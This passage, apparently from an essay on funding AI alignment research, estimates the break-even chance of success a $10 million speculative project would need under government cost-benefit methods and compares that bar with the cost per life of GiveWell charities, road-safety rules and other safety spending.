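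Companies seem more likely to adopt a method they can add cheaply than one that requires them to build AI differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all joined a British-led fund for alignment research, which suggests they want to see the results. But contributing to research costs a large company far less than delaying a product or accepting a weaker one. Every developer able to cause the catastrophe would also have to use the method, including any that never joined the fund.

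### What the field spends

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, many of them best guesses, add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total. The amount that goes to alignment research alone is uncertain because the entries overlap a little, include policy and training, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

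Even so, the growth in spending changes one earlier result. If the world spends $1.8 billion a year instead of $100 million, Jones's rough rule implies that an extra $10 million would lower a 1% risk by about 1 in 18 million, instead of 1 in a million.

Speculative programmes get a small part of this money. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for a programme whose core ARIA describes as a "mathematical assurance toolkit for AI". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, the fund that the AI companies joined. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund has £27 million for work in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts a typical grant at £50,000 to £1 million, so the foundation's $10 million would pay for several of the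 largest.

Individual agendas are smaller still. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who leads work on the learning-theoretic agenda, has funding until about the end of 2027 from AISI, ARIA and others, according to the Israeli non-profit ALTER (2026). If a group had ten theorists at 300,000 dollars a year each, it would cost 3 million dollars a year, and the foundation could fund it for a little over three years.

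### What the next researcher adds

One shortcut is to estimate what the whole field will achieve and divide by the number of people in it. Someone considering a career in AI safety did this in an online post. They gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in worlds where AI would otherwise be misaligned, and divided this by the expected size of the field. They concluded that it would take an unusual combination of confident beliefs to think such a career wasn't extremely valuable.

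A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, while a person choosing a career needs to know the marginal one. Ord drew the same distinction about the government package. A field of 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, because the first 500 would work on the most promising problems. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of total effort removes a similar share of the risk.

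Suppose, as an illustration of how large the error can be, that each doubling of the field adds one percentage point to its chance of averting disaster. Going from 1 researcher to about 1,000 takes ten doublings, which gives the 10% in the estimate. Dividing that by 1,000 credits each researcher with a 1-in-10,000 chance of averting disaster. But one more researcher is only 0.0014 of a doubling, which adds a chance of about 1 in 69,000. The average therefore overstates the next researcher's effect nearly sevenfold. Under this assumption, the factor is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of researchers.

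The size of the correction depends on how much risk another doubling of the field would remove now, so it isn't always this large. The commenter thought the answer might be only a bit lower than the original if another doubling would still remove 5 to 10% of the risk. In a field of 1,000, the next person would then remove between 1/14,000 and 1/7,000 of the risk. The person who made the estimate accepted the point and added a correction based on how much worse the field would do at half its size.

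Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve fits research. One brilliant researcher might be unable to solve alignment alone, while an organisation built around the same ideas could do it. Jones's model doesn't allow for returns that rise until the group reaches a threshold size. A funder who doesn't know the threshold can still calculate an expected return. If the number of people needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each of the first ten people adds a tenth of the total value in expectation.

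Crowding and thresholds can both affect the same grant. The field as a whole has 1.8 billion dollars coming in and may have already funded its best ideas, and more money could mostly raise the salaries of the few people able to do the work. A theoretical agenda with ten people might still be too small to be productive. But it may be small because most researchers judged that it wouldn't work, so a small budget isn't evidence of high returns.

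AISI's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of what more funding would support. It received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. An extra million pounds would have gone to the best of the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down, so their quality is a better guide to the value of more money than the average quality of the 60 winners. If reviewers saw little difference between the 60th proposal and the 61st, crowding isn't yet severe. AISI has since written on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so some good proposals may be looking for another funder.

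### AI systems that prove theorems

AI systems now prove major theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades without success. Few forecasters expected this. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening so early, and specialists had given 8.6%.

This ought to matter for agendas that consist largely of mathematics, but the famous theorems aren't about alignment, so what follows is inference. An AI system that can prove hard statements should make it cheaper to settle precise conjectures, and the heuristic-explanations and learning-theoretic agendas have some of these. A funder might then get more from buying computing time than from hiring another theorist. The saving is probably smaller in agent foundations, where much of the work is deciding what words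 like "agent" should mean. A proof about the wrong definition is useless for alignment even if a computer has checked it, and proof checkers can't confirm that a theorem's assumptions hold for a real neural network.

The effect on the whole chain is harder to predict. Faster mathematics makes success more likely and brings the result forward, but general progress in AI also brings dangerous systems forward and weakens the no-substitute link. If an AI system in 2028 could prove in a week what a team would spend from now until then proving, the team's work would bring the result forward by only a week. Work on formulating the right problems would hold its value better, because the AI system would need those problems before it could start.

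There is little direct evidence yet. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that in 2025 its theory was advancing faster than at any time since 2022, but that was before AI systems began to settle major open problems. An agenda's supporters could test the inference by listing the conjectures they most want settled, giving them to the best available AI system, and reporting how many it settles and whether any answers change their plans.

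### Putting ranges through the chain

No link has a reliable value, so we can give each a range: 0.4% to 20% for the catastrophe; 0.1% to 10% for success; 10% to 60% each for timing, adoption and the absence of a substitute; and 5% to 50% for the share of risk removed. Only the catastrophe range is based on surveys.

If every link is at its lowest value, the project lowers the risk by 1 in 5 billion, which saves fewer than two lives in expectation. If every link is at its highest, it lowers the risk by about 1 in 460, which saves about 17 million lives in expectation. But the six estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If we treat each range as 90% likely to contain the true value, with independent errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the project most likely lowers the risk by between 1 in 55 million and 1 in 42,000. The median is about 1 in 1.5 million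 and the mean about 1 in 140,000.

The mean is more than ten times the median because a few favourable combinations pull it up. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found a similar gap when he multiplied uncertain probabilities to estimate the risk of catastrophe itself. His best estimate of that risk was 1.6%, but he warned that "means are misleading" in such cases and preferred to show the whole distribution. When readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, disputed his way of averaging, he replied that he had sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but that there was also a reasonable case for the simple mean.

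A funder who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation is right to use the simple mean for its own uncertainty. If a project is equally likely to have a 10% or a 0.1% chance of success, its overall chance is about 5%, not the 1% given by the geometric mean. The geometric mean makes more sense for combining the opinions of several people, some of whom may be badly wrong. But the simple mean depends heavily on the top of each range, where the evidence is weakest. If the highest plausible chance of success is 1% instead of 10%, the mean falls to about 1 in 930,000.

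On these ranges, uncertainty about the agenda's chance of success accounts for about 40% of the spread in the estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, and uncertainty about the chance of catastrophe accounts for about 30%. A foundation with a month to investigate would therefore learn more by asking three independent mathematicians whether the agenda can work than by running another survey on whether AI will kill everyone.

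## Calculating the chance of success a project needs

Estimates of how much the foundation's project might reduce the risk ran from 1 in 5 billion to 1 in 460. A funder who doesn't trust any number in that range can instead start from the project's cost and work out its break-even success probability, which is how likely the project would have to be to succeed to justify that cost. The funder then only has to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower, which is easier than estimating it.

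American agencies do something similar for rules whose benefits they can't estimate. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applied the method to a proposal to require Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or an approved card. The rule would cost a few hundred million dollars a year, and nobody knew how much terrorism it would stop. The paper used a model built for insurers and a range of estimates of the value of preventing deaths and injuries to put the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. Dividing the cost by the loss showed that the rule had to prevent 7% to 13% of the loss to be worthwhile. Officials could then consider whether border checks were likely to prevent that much.

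### The break-even formula

Suppose a project lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δ. Each person's risk of death falls by Δ, which is worth Δ × *V* to them, where *V* is the value of a statistical life (VSL). For *N* people the total is Δ × *N* × *V*. We then multiply by a discount factor *d*, because the deaths would have come later, and by the share *s* of the benefit that goes to people alive today. The project passes the cost-benefit test if the result is at least its cost, *C*. Solving for Δ gives the smallest absolute risk reduction that passes:

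Δ = *C* ÷ (*N* × *V* × *d* × *s*)

With an annual discount rate *r* and a wait of *t* years, *d* is 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

To get from there to a chance of success, we use the chain of links from the research to the lives saved. The project's risk reduction is the probability of catastrophe without it (*R*), times the chance that the research succeeds (*p*), times the chance that everything after success also goes right (*q*). So the break-even success probability is

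*p* = Δ ÷ (*R* × *q*)

Here *q* is the chance that the last four links all hold: the method is ready in time, developers use it, nobody else would have found it, and it prevents the catastrophe.

If the formula gives a *p* above 1, the project fails the test even if its research is certain to succeed. LaTourrette and Willis likewise note that a regulation that costs more than the whole expected loss can't pay for itself, however well it works.

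### The 10 million dollar project

The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), which covers regulations as well as other federal programmes, supplies some of the inputs. It sets a base-case discount rate of 7%, roughly the pre-tax return on private investments at the time. Under the circular, analysts should focus on benefits to US citizens and report any effects abroad separately. The office replaced the circular in 2023, but its director, Russell Vought, reinstated the 1992 version in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025).

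The circular also requires analysts to count only incremental benefits, so they can't credit a subsidy with anything that would have happened without it. *q* therefore has to include the chance that nobody else would have found the method.

For the other inputs, we can use the US Department of Transportation's current VSL and the 80% share that Shulman and Thornley calculated for a catastrophe ten years away. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe without the research is 5%, and that *q* is 10%.

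| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all American lives | 340 million × $14.2 million | $4.83 quadrillion |
| Value if the deaths would come in ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $2.45 quadrillion |
| Part that goes to people alive today | × 80% | $1.96 quadrillion |
| Risk reduction needed | $10 million ÷ $1.96 quadrillion | 5.1 in a billion |
| Chance of success needed | ÷ (5% × 10%) | 1 in 980,000 |

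The project costs about 3 cents per American, so it passes the test if the reduction in risk is worth that much to each of them. This requires its research to have about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

The required risk reduction, 5.1 in a billion, would save about 1.7 Americans in expectation, and about 40 people worldwide. At $14.2 million per life, a $10 million project would need to save 0.7 of a life if the benefit came today. The requirement rises to 1.7 because the lives are saved ten years from now and a fifth of the benefit goes to people not yet born.

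The 10% for *q* is generous. The four links in the invented example in the table of links multiply to 1.2%, and setting them all to the top of their ranges gives only about 11%. The next table therefore shows the chance of success a project needs when *q* is 10% and when it is 1.2%, at different costs.

| Cost | Risk reduction needed | Chance of success needed if *q* is 10% | Chance of success needed if *q* is 1.2% |
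|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 9.8 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| $10 million | 1 in 196 million | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 118,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 19.6 million | 1 in 98,000 | 1 in 11,800 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 1,180 |

The chance of success a project needs rises in proportion to its cost, but its actual chance may not. A theory group given $1 billion instead of $10 million needs to be 100 times as likely to succeed, and it might struggle to find 100 times as many people who can do the work.

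Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can also calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the project to be worth its cost. If the agenda has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and *q* is 10%, the threshold is about 1 in 20,000. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 would therefore still judge the project worthwhile.

### Which inputs matter most

The circular tells analysts to show how their results change with the discount rate, and we can do the same for every input. Each row below shows the $10 million calculation with only one input changed.

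| Input changed | New value | Chance of success needed | Multiple of the original bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 980,000 | 1 |
| Value of a life | $16.5 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.9 |
| | $7 million | 1 in 480,000 | 2 |
| | $100,000 per year of life | 1 in 300,000 | 3.3 |
| Discount rate | 3% | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.7 |
| | 10% | 1 in 740,000 | 1.3 |
| When the catastrophe would come | 20 years | 1 in 370,000 | 2.6 |
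| | 30 years | 1 in 130,000 | 7.7 |
| Risk of catastrophe | 10% | 1 in 2 million | 0.5 |
| | 1% | 1 in 200,000 | 5 |
| | 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| Later links (*q*) | 1% | 1 in 98,000 | 10 |
| | 0.1% | 1 in 9,800 | 100 |

The $7 million and $16.5 million are the low and high ends of the official range for 2021. The row for years of life uses Shulman and Thornley's estimate that preventing a catastrophe about a decade from now would save Americans 14.6 billion years of life.

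Shulman and Thornley give the share of the benefit that goes to people alive today only for ten years, so the rows for 20 and 30 years rely on an assumption. In a simple population with steady births, where everyone lives to 80, that share would be 77% after ten years, 56% after 20 and 39% after 30. The first figure is close to their 80%, so the table uses 60% for 20 years and 40% for 30. Most of the rise in the required chance of success comes from discounting. If the catastrophe is 30 years away instead of ten, the share halves, but the discount factor falls by nearly three-quarters. At a 3% discount rate, the project would need only a 1-in-400,000 chance of success even if the catastrophe were 30 years away.

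The required chance of success depends most on the later links and the probability of catastrophe. The value of a life and the discount rate, which economists have studied for decades and governments publish, change it by a factor of about three at most. The probability of catastrophe can change it a hundredfold. Some researchers would use a probability well above the table's 10%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses 25% and 75%, at which the project would need a chance of only about 1 in 5 million or 1 in 15 million. The later links can change the required chance even more, since *q* could plausibly be anywhere from 11% down to a few thousandths of a per cent.

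Changing one input at a time can be misleading because some inputs move together. If dangerous AI is 30 years away, discounting makes the project less valuable, but the researchers also have three times as long to finish. Raising the chance that they finish in time from 30% to 90% would offset much of the value lost to discounting.

The required chance of success can also rise sharply when several values are unfavourable at once. With a VSL of $7 million, a catastrophe 30 years away, a 0.1% risk and *q* at 0.1%, the $10 million project needs an 8% chance of success. A project costing more than about $125 million would need a chance above 100%, which is impossible. So the one-in-a-million result holds only for someone who already thinks that AI is fairly dangerous and that companies would probably use a good method if they had one in time.

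Two other choices have less effect on the required chance of success. Shulman and Thornley count catastrophes that kill five people in nine, which would raise it to about 1 in 550,000. A government that wants three dollars back for every dollar spent, as the former British official suggested, would need a chance of about 1 in 330,000.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably to treat a relative reduction in risk as an absolute one. LaTourrette and Willis's 7% to 13% is relative, because it is a share of the existing loss. The 5.1 in a billion is absolute, and as a share of a 5% risk it is about 1 in 10 million. Suppose a team says its work would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. If the risk is 5%, the absolute reduction is 1 in 200,000, so putting 1 in 10,000 into the formula makes the project look 20 times as good as it is. If the risk is 0.1%, the project looks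 1,000 times as good as it is. Writing down the risk before and after the project exposes the mistake, because a 5% risk should fall to 4.9995%, not to 4.99%.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, found a related problem at the US Department of Homeland Security, which often ranked targets by relative risk without asking how large the risks were. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to be hit by terrorists, but also more likely to be hit by a tsunami. Before spending much on tsunami defences, the city would want to know how likely a tsunami is. Similarly, a research agenda can be the most promising in its field and still have too little chance of success to be worth its cost.

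The department also added probabilities when it should have multiplied them. It scored a target out of 80 for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two scores. A vulnerable and important target could therefore get protection even if nobody would attack it. A foundation makes the same mistake if it scores proposals out of ten for importance, chance of success and chance of adoption, then funds the highest totals. A method that no company would use could still score 20 out of 30. A foundation can check its scoring system by setting any one score to zero and seeing whether the total also falls to zero.

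Another mistake is to treat the probability of catastrophe as the amount by which the project reduces it. Five per cent of $1.96 quadrillion is $98 trillion, so a $10 million project would seem to return nearly ten million times its cost. This calculation ignores what the project achieves, so a project with the same budget that achieved nothing would get the same result.

Double-counting survival is harder to spot. About 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of something else within ten years, and Shulman and Thornley's 80% already allows for this. Subtracting those people again lowers the share to 75% and raises the chance of success a project needs by about 7%. A more serious error is to add the value of people's remaining years to the value of their lives. The VSL already includes those years, so adding 40 years at $355,000 each counts them twice and halves the required chance. Double-counting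 can also occur in the chain of probabilities. If a reviewer defines success as preventing the catastrophe, their estimate already includes timing and adoption, so multiplying it by *q* would make the project look worse than it is.

Finally, a funder can't estimate the benefit of a whole field by multiplying one project's result by the number of projects. In the invented example, the project lowered the risk by 6 in a million. Multiplying that by ten thousand projects, costing $100 billion, gives a reduction of 6 percentage points, although the whole risk is only 5%. Multiplying overstates the benefit even with far fewer projects, because each success makes the next one less useful. If ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding the same method, adding their chances gives 200%, but the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. The tenth team raises that chance by less than 3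 percentage points. Martin and Pindyck's warning about averting catastrophes applies here too, since ten projects can each be worth funding alone without all ten being worth funding together. A funder has to recalculate the links after each grant, especially the chance that nobody else finds the method.

### Why passing is weak evidence

If a project needs only a one-in-a-million chance of success, nearly any project with a believable way to affect the AI systems that matter will pass, because few reviewers could justify a lower estimate. This includes projects that most experts think are poor. Suppose a foundation receives 100 proposals, of which ten are promising. If all ten pass and so do 80 of the others, the share of promising proposals rises from 10% to 11%.

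Failing a break-even test can be much more informative than passing one. Mueller and Stewart used such a test to judge the extra money that the United States was spending on homeland security a decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To be worth its cost, the spending had to stop 1,667 attacks a year that would each have done $100 million of damage, or more than four a day. They concluded that the spending was excessive, and it is hard to disagree when the requirement is so far from anything that happened. They also dismissed the question of whether the spending had made Americans safer, because even one guard at one building does that, "however microscopically." A very low bar for alignment research is only a little more demanding than asking whether the research helps at all.

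Some estimates put the return on the foundation's project below its cost. Jones's main model implies that $10 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 900 million, which would return 22 cents per dollar. With every link at its lowest value, the return is 4 cents. His rough rule, applied at the field's current level of spending, gives a return of about $11 per dollar, and the mean from the ranges for the six links implies about $1,400 per dollar. Because the results vary this much, the test mostly reflects what the funder already believed about the research.

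Legal scholars have had the same argument about regulation. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, wants agencies to rely on break-even analysis when they can't put a number on benefits. He thinks it works best when an agency can at least set an upper or lower limit on the benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied that agencies turn to this method only when they know too little to make an estimate, so they may also know too little to set a reliable limit. He worried that the method's simplicity would make officials too confident in subjective judgements. The Office of Management and Budget recommends that agencies report break-even figures but, as he notes, doesn't treat them as decisive.

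Farber's criticism applies more strongly to alignment research. Officials deciding whether border checks would prevent 7% of the losses from terrorism could at least argue about how terrorists enter the country. Reviewers have no comparable way to decide whether a mathematical programme's chance of success is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

He also points out that it is a mistake to ask only whether the benefits will *probably* exceed the break-even point, because a small chance of a very large benefit can matter more. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that an agenda is hopeless but thinks there is a 10% chance that its odds of success are 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000, about 100 times the break-even point, even though the agenda is most likely worthless. This is a correct use of expected value, but it makes the test even easier to pass, since the funder needs only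 a slight suspicion that the agenda might work.

At such low probabilities, the possibility of harm matters too. The formula assumes that the research either helps or does nothing. But a 2-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, for example by making an unsafe system look ready for release, is about 400 times the reduction in risk the project needs to break even. A reviewer who can't rule out a chance of harm that small can't be sure that a project that barely passes is better than nothing. A project with a 1-in-100 chance of success is much less likely to do more harm than good, because on the same assumptions it would lower the risk by about 1 in 20,000.

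The $10 million also understates the cost if the researchers are hard to replace. The budget office's circular defines the cost of a resource as what it would return in its best alternative use. If the same ten theorists would otherwise do ordinary alignment work that lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million, their time is worth about $196 million by the government's measure. The speculative agenda would then need a 1-in-50,000 chance of success, about 20 times the original threshold, to be better than that work. The money also has other uses, some of which save lives for much less than the $14.2 million at which the government values each one.

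## Comparing the research with other ways of saving lives

A 10-million-dollar project that only just meets the government's cost-benefit test would save about 40 people worldwide in expectation. A health charity that saves a life for every 5,000 dollars would save 2,000 people with the same money, and those 2,000 lives are the project's opportunity cost. A foundation that chose the project because its benefits exceeded its costs would therefore save about 1,960 fewer people than if it had funded the charity.

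A government can, in principle, raise more money whenever a new project is worth more to people than it costs them. A foundation with a fixed budget can't, so each grant rules out another. GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimates in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) that 10,000 dollars might double what about 15 very poor people can consume for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria.

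### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell (2021, figures last updated November 2025) estimates that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,500, malaria medicine for $4,000, cash incentives for vaccination for $4,500 and mosquito nets for $5,500. Protecting one child with malaria medicine costs about $7, but most of these children would have survived without it, so saving one life requires protecting nearly 600 children.

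These are averages over grants from 2022 to 2024, and the next grant may do less good. In March 2024 GiveWell funded malaria medicine in the Nigerian state of Borno at about $3,500 per life saved and in Togo at about $6,500. It decides what to fund by comparing each programme with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell lowered its minimum this year from 8 times the benchmark to 6 because it expected to have more money. Using GiveWell's published values, we calculate that a programme exactly at the minimum would now cost about $7,000 per life saved, up from about $5,300, if its only benefit were preventing deaths at ages one to four. Most programmes GiveWell funds do better than the minimum.

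The price could rise further as more donors arrive. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the AI safety totals, also gives heavily to global health. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) also lowered the bar for its health grants, which now have to save a year of healthy life for every $100. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that more money lowers what the next dollar achieves, but expects GiveWell to keep finding more good opportunities than it can pay for. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* estimates that the charity could use $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. So global health is a real alternative to alignment research even for a funder with a billion dollars.

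GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough", and in *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* it considers one way they could be too favourable. GiveWell assumes in its models that a charity saves different children each year, but the same frail child might need saving several times before the age of five.

Governments accept much higher costs per life saved. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, required automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that this will cost $354 million a year and prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries. Converting the injuries into fractions of a death, NHTSA puts the cost per life at $550,000 to $680,000. The rule easily passed a cost-benefit test, because the Department of Transportation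 then valued a life at $11.6 million. Asteroid defence costs about the same per life as the braking rule, by Chevalier's estimate. Both cost more than 100 times as much per life as the charities.

The foundation's project would need about a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, before any discount for delay, to save Americans as cheaply as the braking rule does. That is roughly ten times the chance the cost-benefit test requires, so a government with a limited safety budget should also want a project to do more than barely pass that test.

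### The charity bar

We can apply the break-even formula to this stricter test by replacing the money value of a life with the charity's cost of saving one. The research must then reduce the risk by at least the number of lives the charity would save with the same money, divided by the number of people alive. At $5,000 a life, $10 million would save 2,000 people out of 8.2 billion, so a $10 million project has to lower the risk by about 2.4 in ten million. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% and there is a 10% chance that everything after success also goes right, the project needs about a 1-in-20,000 chance of success. A $1 billion programme needs about a 0.5% chance.

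The government values a life at 2,840 times what the charity spends to save one, but the chance of success the research needs is only about 48 times as high in this comparison as in the government's test. That is because the government's test included only 340 million Americans and discounted later benefits, while this comparison includes everyone and doesn't discount. A foundation has to count the same people for the charity as for the research. If it counted children in Nigeria for the charity but only Americans for the research, the research would need about a 1 in 850 chance of success.

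The charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a catastrophe. GiveWell (2025) assigns a value of 127 to preventing a death at ages one to four, 86 at age 40, and 12 over age 80. If we treat the average victim as a 40-year-old, preventing a child's death counts for about 1.5 times as much. IDinsight found a similar ratio in a survey of poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued preventing the death of a child under five at $65,906 and of anyone older at $40,721. GiveWell (2017) found that most other analyses used a ratio between 1 and 2.

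The table shows how the price and the age adjustment change the bar, with the same 5% risk and 10% for the later links.

| Charity's cost per life | Weight on each child saved | Risk reduction needed for $10 million | Chance of success needed for $10 million | Chance of success needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 1 in 4.1 million | 1 in 20,500 | 0.5% |
| $3,500 | 1 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 14,400 | 0.7% |
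| $3,500 | 1.5 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 9,600 | 1.0% |
| $7,000 | 1 | 1 in 5.7 million | 1 in 28,700 | 0.3% |
| $7,000 | 1.5 | 1 in 3.8 million | 1 in 19,100 | 0.5% |

At GiveWell's current minimum, the higher price and the age adjustment nearly cancel, so the required chance is close to 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe is ten years away and about 80% of the benefit goes to people alive today, as it does for Americans, the required chance rises by a quarter. It falls slightly because a child saved from malaria could still die in an AI catastrophe, so a 5% risk of one reduces the value of the charity's work by up to 5%.

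These adjustments are small compared with disagreement about AI. If the later links have a 1.2% chance of holding, as in the invented example, the $10 million project needs a 1-in-2,500 chance of success and the $1 billion programme needs a 4% chance. For someone who also puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, the smaller project needs a 2% chance and the larger one fails even if it is certain to succeed. The charity bar is therefore high enough to rule out some projects that a reasonable person might propose, which the government's test rarely does.

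### Lewis's estimate

In 2018 Lewis examined how much good reducing extinction risk does if only existing people matter. He used a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died at once, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 a year, and that spending $1 billion in a given year would remove 1% of that year's risk.

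Using ranges for these inputs, Lewis estimated an expected saving of about 330,000 years of life per billion dollars. The mean cost was $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He concluded that this was good value by the standards of health care in rich countries but worse value than the best global health programmes. He added that we should be suspicious if a person-affecting view made reducing extinction risk the best value.

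The two results don't match, since $1 billion for 330,000 years is about $3,000 a year. This is probably because the model averages the cost per year over many random draws, and draws where the money achieves almost nothing raise that average. A funder who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should divide the cost by the expected years, which gives the lower figure. That is still 30 times Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 a year.

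His shortcut also probably underestimates the years lost. People who have reached 38 can expect to live past the life expectancy at birth, and half the world's people are under about 31.

Several commenters thought the 1% risk was too low, and one preferred 5% by 2100. Another calculated a cost of about $40 per year of life by assuming that a single payment of $1 billion would remove 1% of the century's risk. Lewis replied that in his model the payment must be repeated every year. Alignment research may fit the commenter's assumption better, because a method that works keeps working after the grant ends. But the $40 figure is based on the deaths of everyone alive at each point in the century, and most people alive today will be dead well before 2100.

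A commenter also questioned whether an average year of life is good for the person living it. Lewis cited a survey in which Egypt was the only country where fewer than half of respondents called themselves happy, though many poorer countries were missing. Someone else objected that Lewis had left out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone, and thought including them might make the spending ten times as valuable.

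Since 2018 the population has grown to 8.2 billion, and many experts now put the risk from AI alone above Lewis's figure for all causes. If we assume a 5% risk spread over the next 25 years and keep his other assumptions, the cost falls to about $190 per year of life, or $6,100 per life saved, which is close to the charity bar. However, a billion dollars may no longer remove 1% of the risk, because it would have been a vast increase in AI safety spending when Lewis wrote, and donors now expect to spend more than that in a year.

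### Mainstream safety work and pandemic prevention

One commenter on Lewis's post estimated in 2017 that AI safety research could save lives for $125 each. The estimate assumed a 10% risk within 50 years and that an extra $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. With a 5% risk and today's population, the same assumption about the extra $1 billion gives about $240 per life. To match a charity that saves lives for $5,000 each, the $1 billion would have to remove only about one two-thousandth of the risk.

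Jones's rough rule is less favourable to the research. At the field's present level of spending and a 5% risk, it implies a cost of about $4,400 per life, which is about the same as for the charities. At a 1% risk, the cost is $22,000, about five times as much as for the charities.

Pandemic prevention looks more expensive if we count only deaths from the very worst pandemics. Lewis borrowed his cost assumption from research on biological risks, so his estimate is partly an estimate for pandemics. A commenter quoted a paper on those risks that put the cost at between $1,300 and $52,000 per year of life saved, with a 5% discount rate. Including smaller outbreaks would lower the cost, as it does for the pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package.

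The next table compares these options on one scale, counting only people alive now. The two rows based on Shulman and Thornley's package rest on the assumption that it reduces every risk by the same proportion.

| Use of the money | Approximate cost per life |
|---|---|
| Automatic braking rule | $550,000 to $680,000 |
| Pandemic measures in the package, without smaller pandemics | $400,000 |
| Lewis's original estimate | $100,000 to $300,000 |
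| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500 to $5,500 |
| AI safety at present spending, by Jones's rough rule with a 5% risk | $4,400 |
| AI measures in the package | $3,900 |
| Speculative project, median of the ranges for the six links | $1,800 |
| Speculative project, mean of the same ranges | $170 |

The speculative project seems to do much more good than the charities, but much of that difference depends on the ranges, most of which aren't based on data. Even with those ranges, the project has about a one-in-three chance of doing less good than the charities. Lowering the highest plausible chance of success from 10% to 1% raises the mean cost from $170 to about $1,100. We also can't use the table to judge whether speculative alignment work is better than mainstream work, because those rows come from different models.

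### Passing both bars and still losing

To compare the two kinds of alignment research fairly, we need to do the same calculation for both. In the invented example, the speculative project lowered the risk by 6 in a million. We can imagine a mainstream project with the same budget and the same 5% risk of catastrophe. It has a 50% chance of producing a method that works, a 90% chance of finishing in time and an 80% chance of adoption. Companies would probably have done the work anyway, so there is only a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the method. The method would prevent 0.5% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying all these figures together gives a risk reduction of 9 in a million.

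The speculative project would save about 49,000 people in expectation, nearly 25 times as many as the charity, but the mainstream project would save about 25,000 more, or 74,000. To match that, the speculative project would need a 1.5% chance of success rather than 1%. With other equally plausible numbers, it would save more people than the mainstream project, particularly if companies were certain to fund the mainstream work themselves. A proposal that would save more people than the charity is therefore worth considering, but a foundation still has to compare it with the best other proposal it could fund.

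### Funding several approaches at once

Some of the money may still do more good in an approach that looks worse on average. Suppose the leading approach has a 20% chance of solving the problem, and another $10 million would raise that to only 22%, because a second team would run into most of the same obstacles. Spending the $10 million on an unrelated approach with a 5% chance of success would raise the overall chance to 24%, since it might work where the leading one fails, so it would be the better use of the money. If it would fail for the same reasons as the leading approach, though, it would add nothing.

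Coefficient Giving uses similar reasoning to divide money among its health grants. Moving money to the kind of grant that does more good per dollar helps more people at no extra cost, but the advantage shrinks as the best opportunities are funded. A very large funder following this rule will therefore support several approaches. A foundation with $10 million is too small to change returns much across a field expected to receive $1.8 billion this year, so it can reasonably put everything into one neglected project and leave others to fund the rest.

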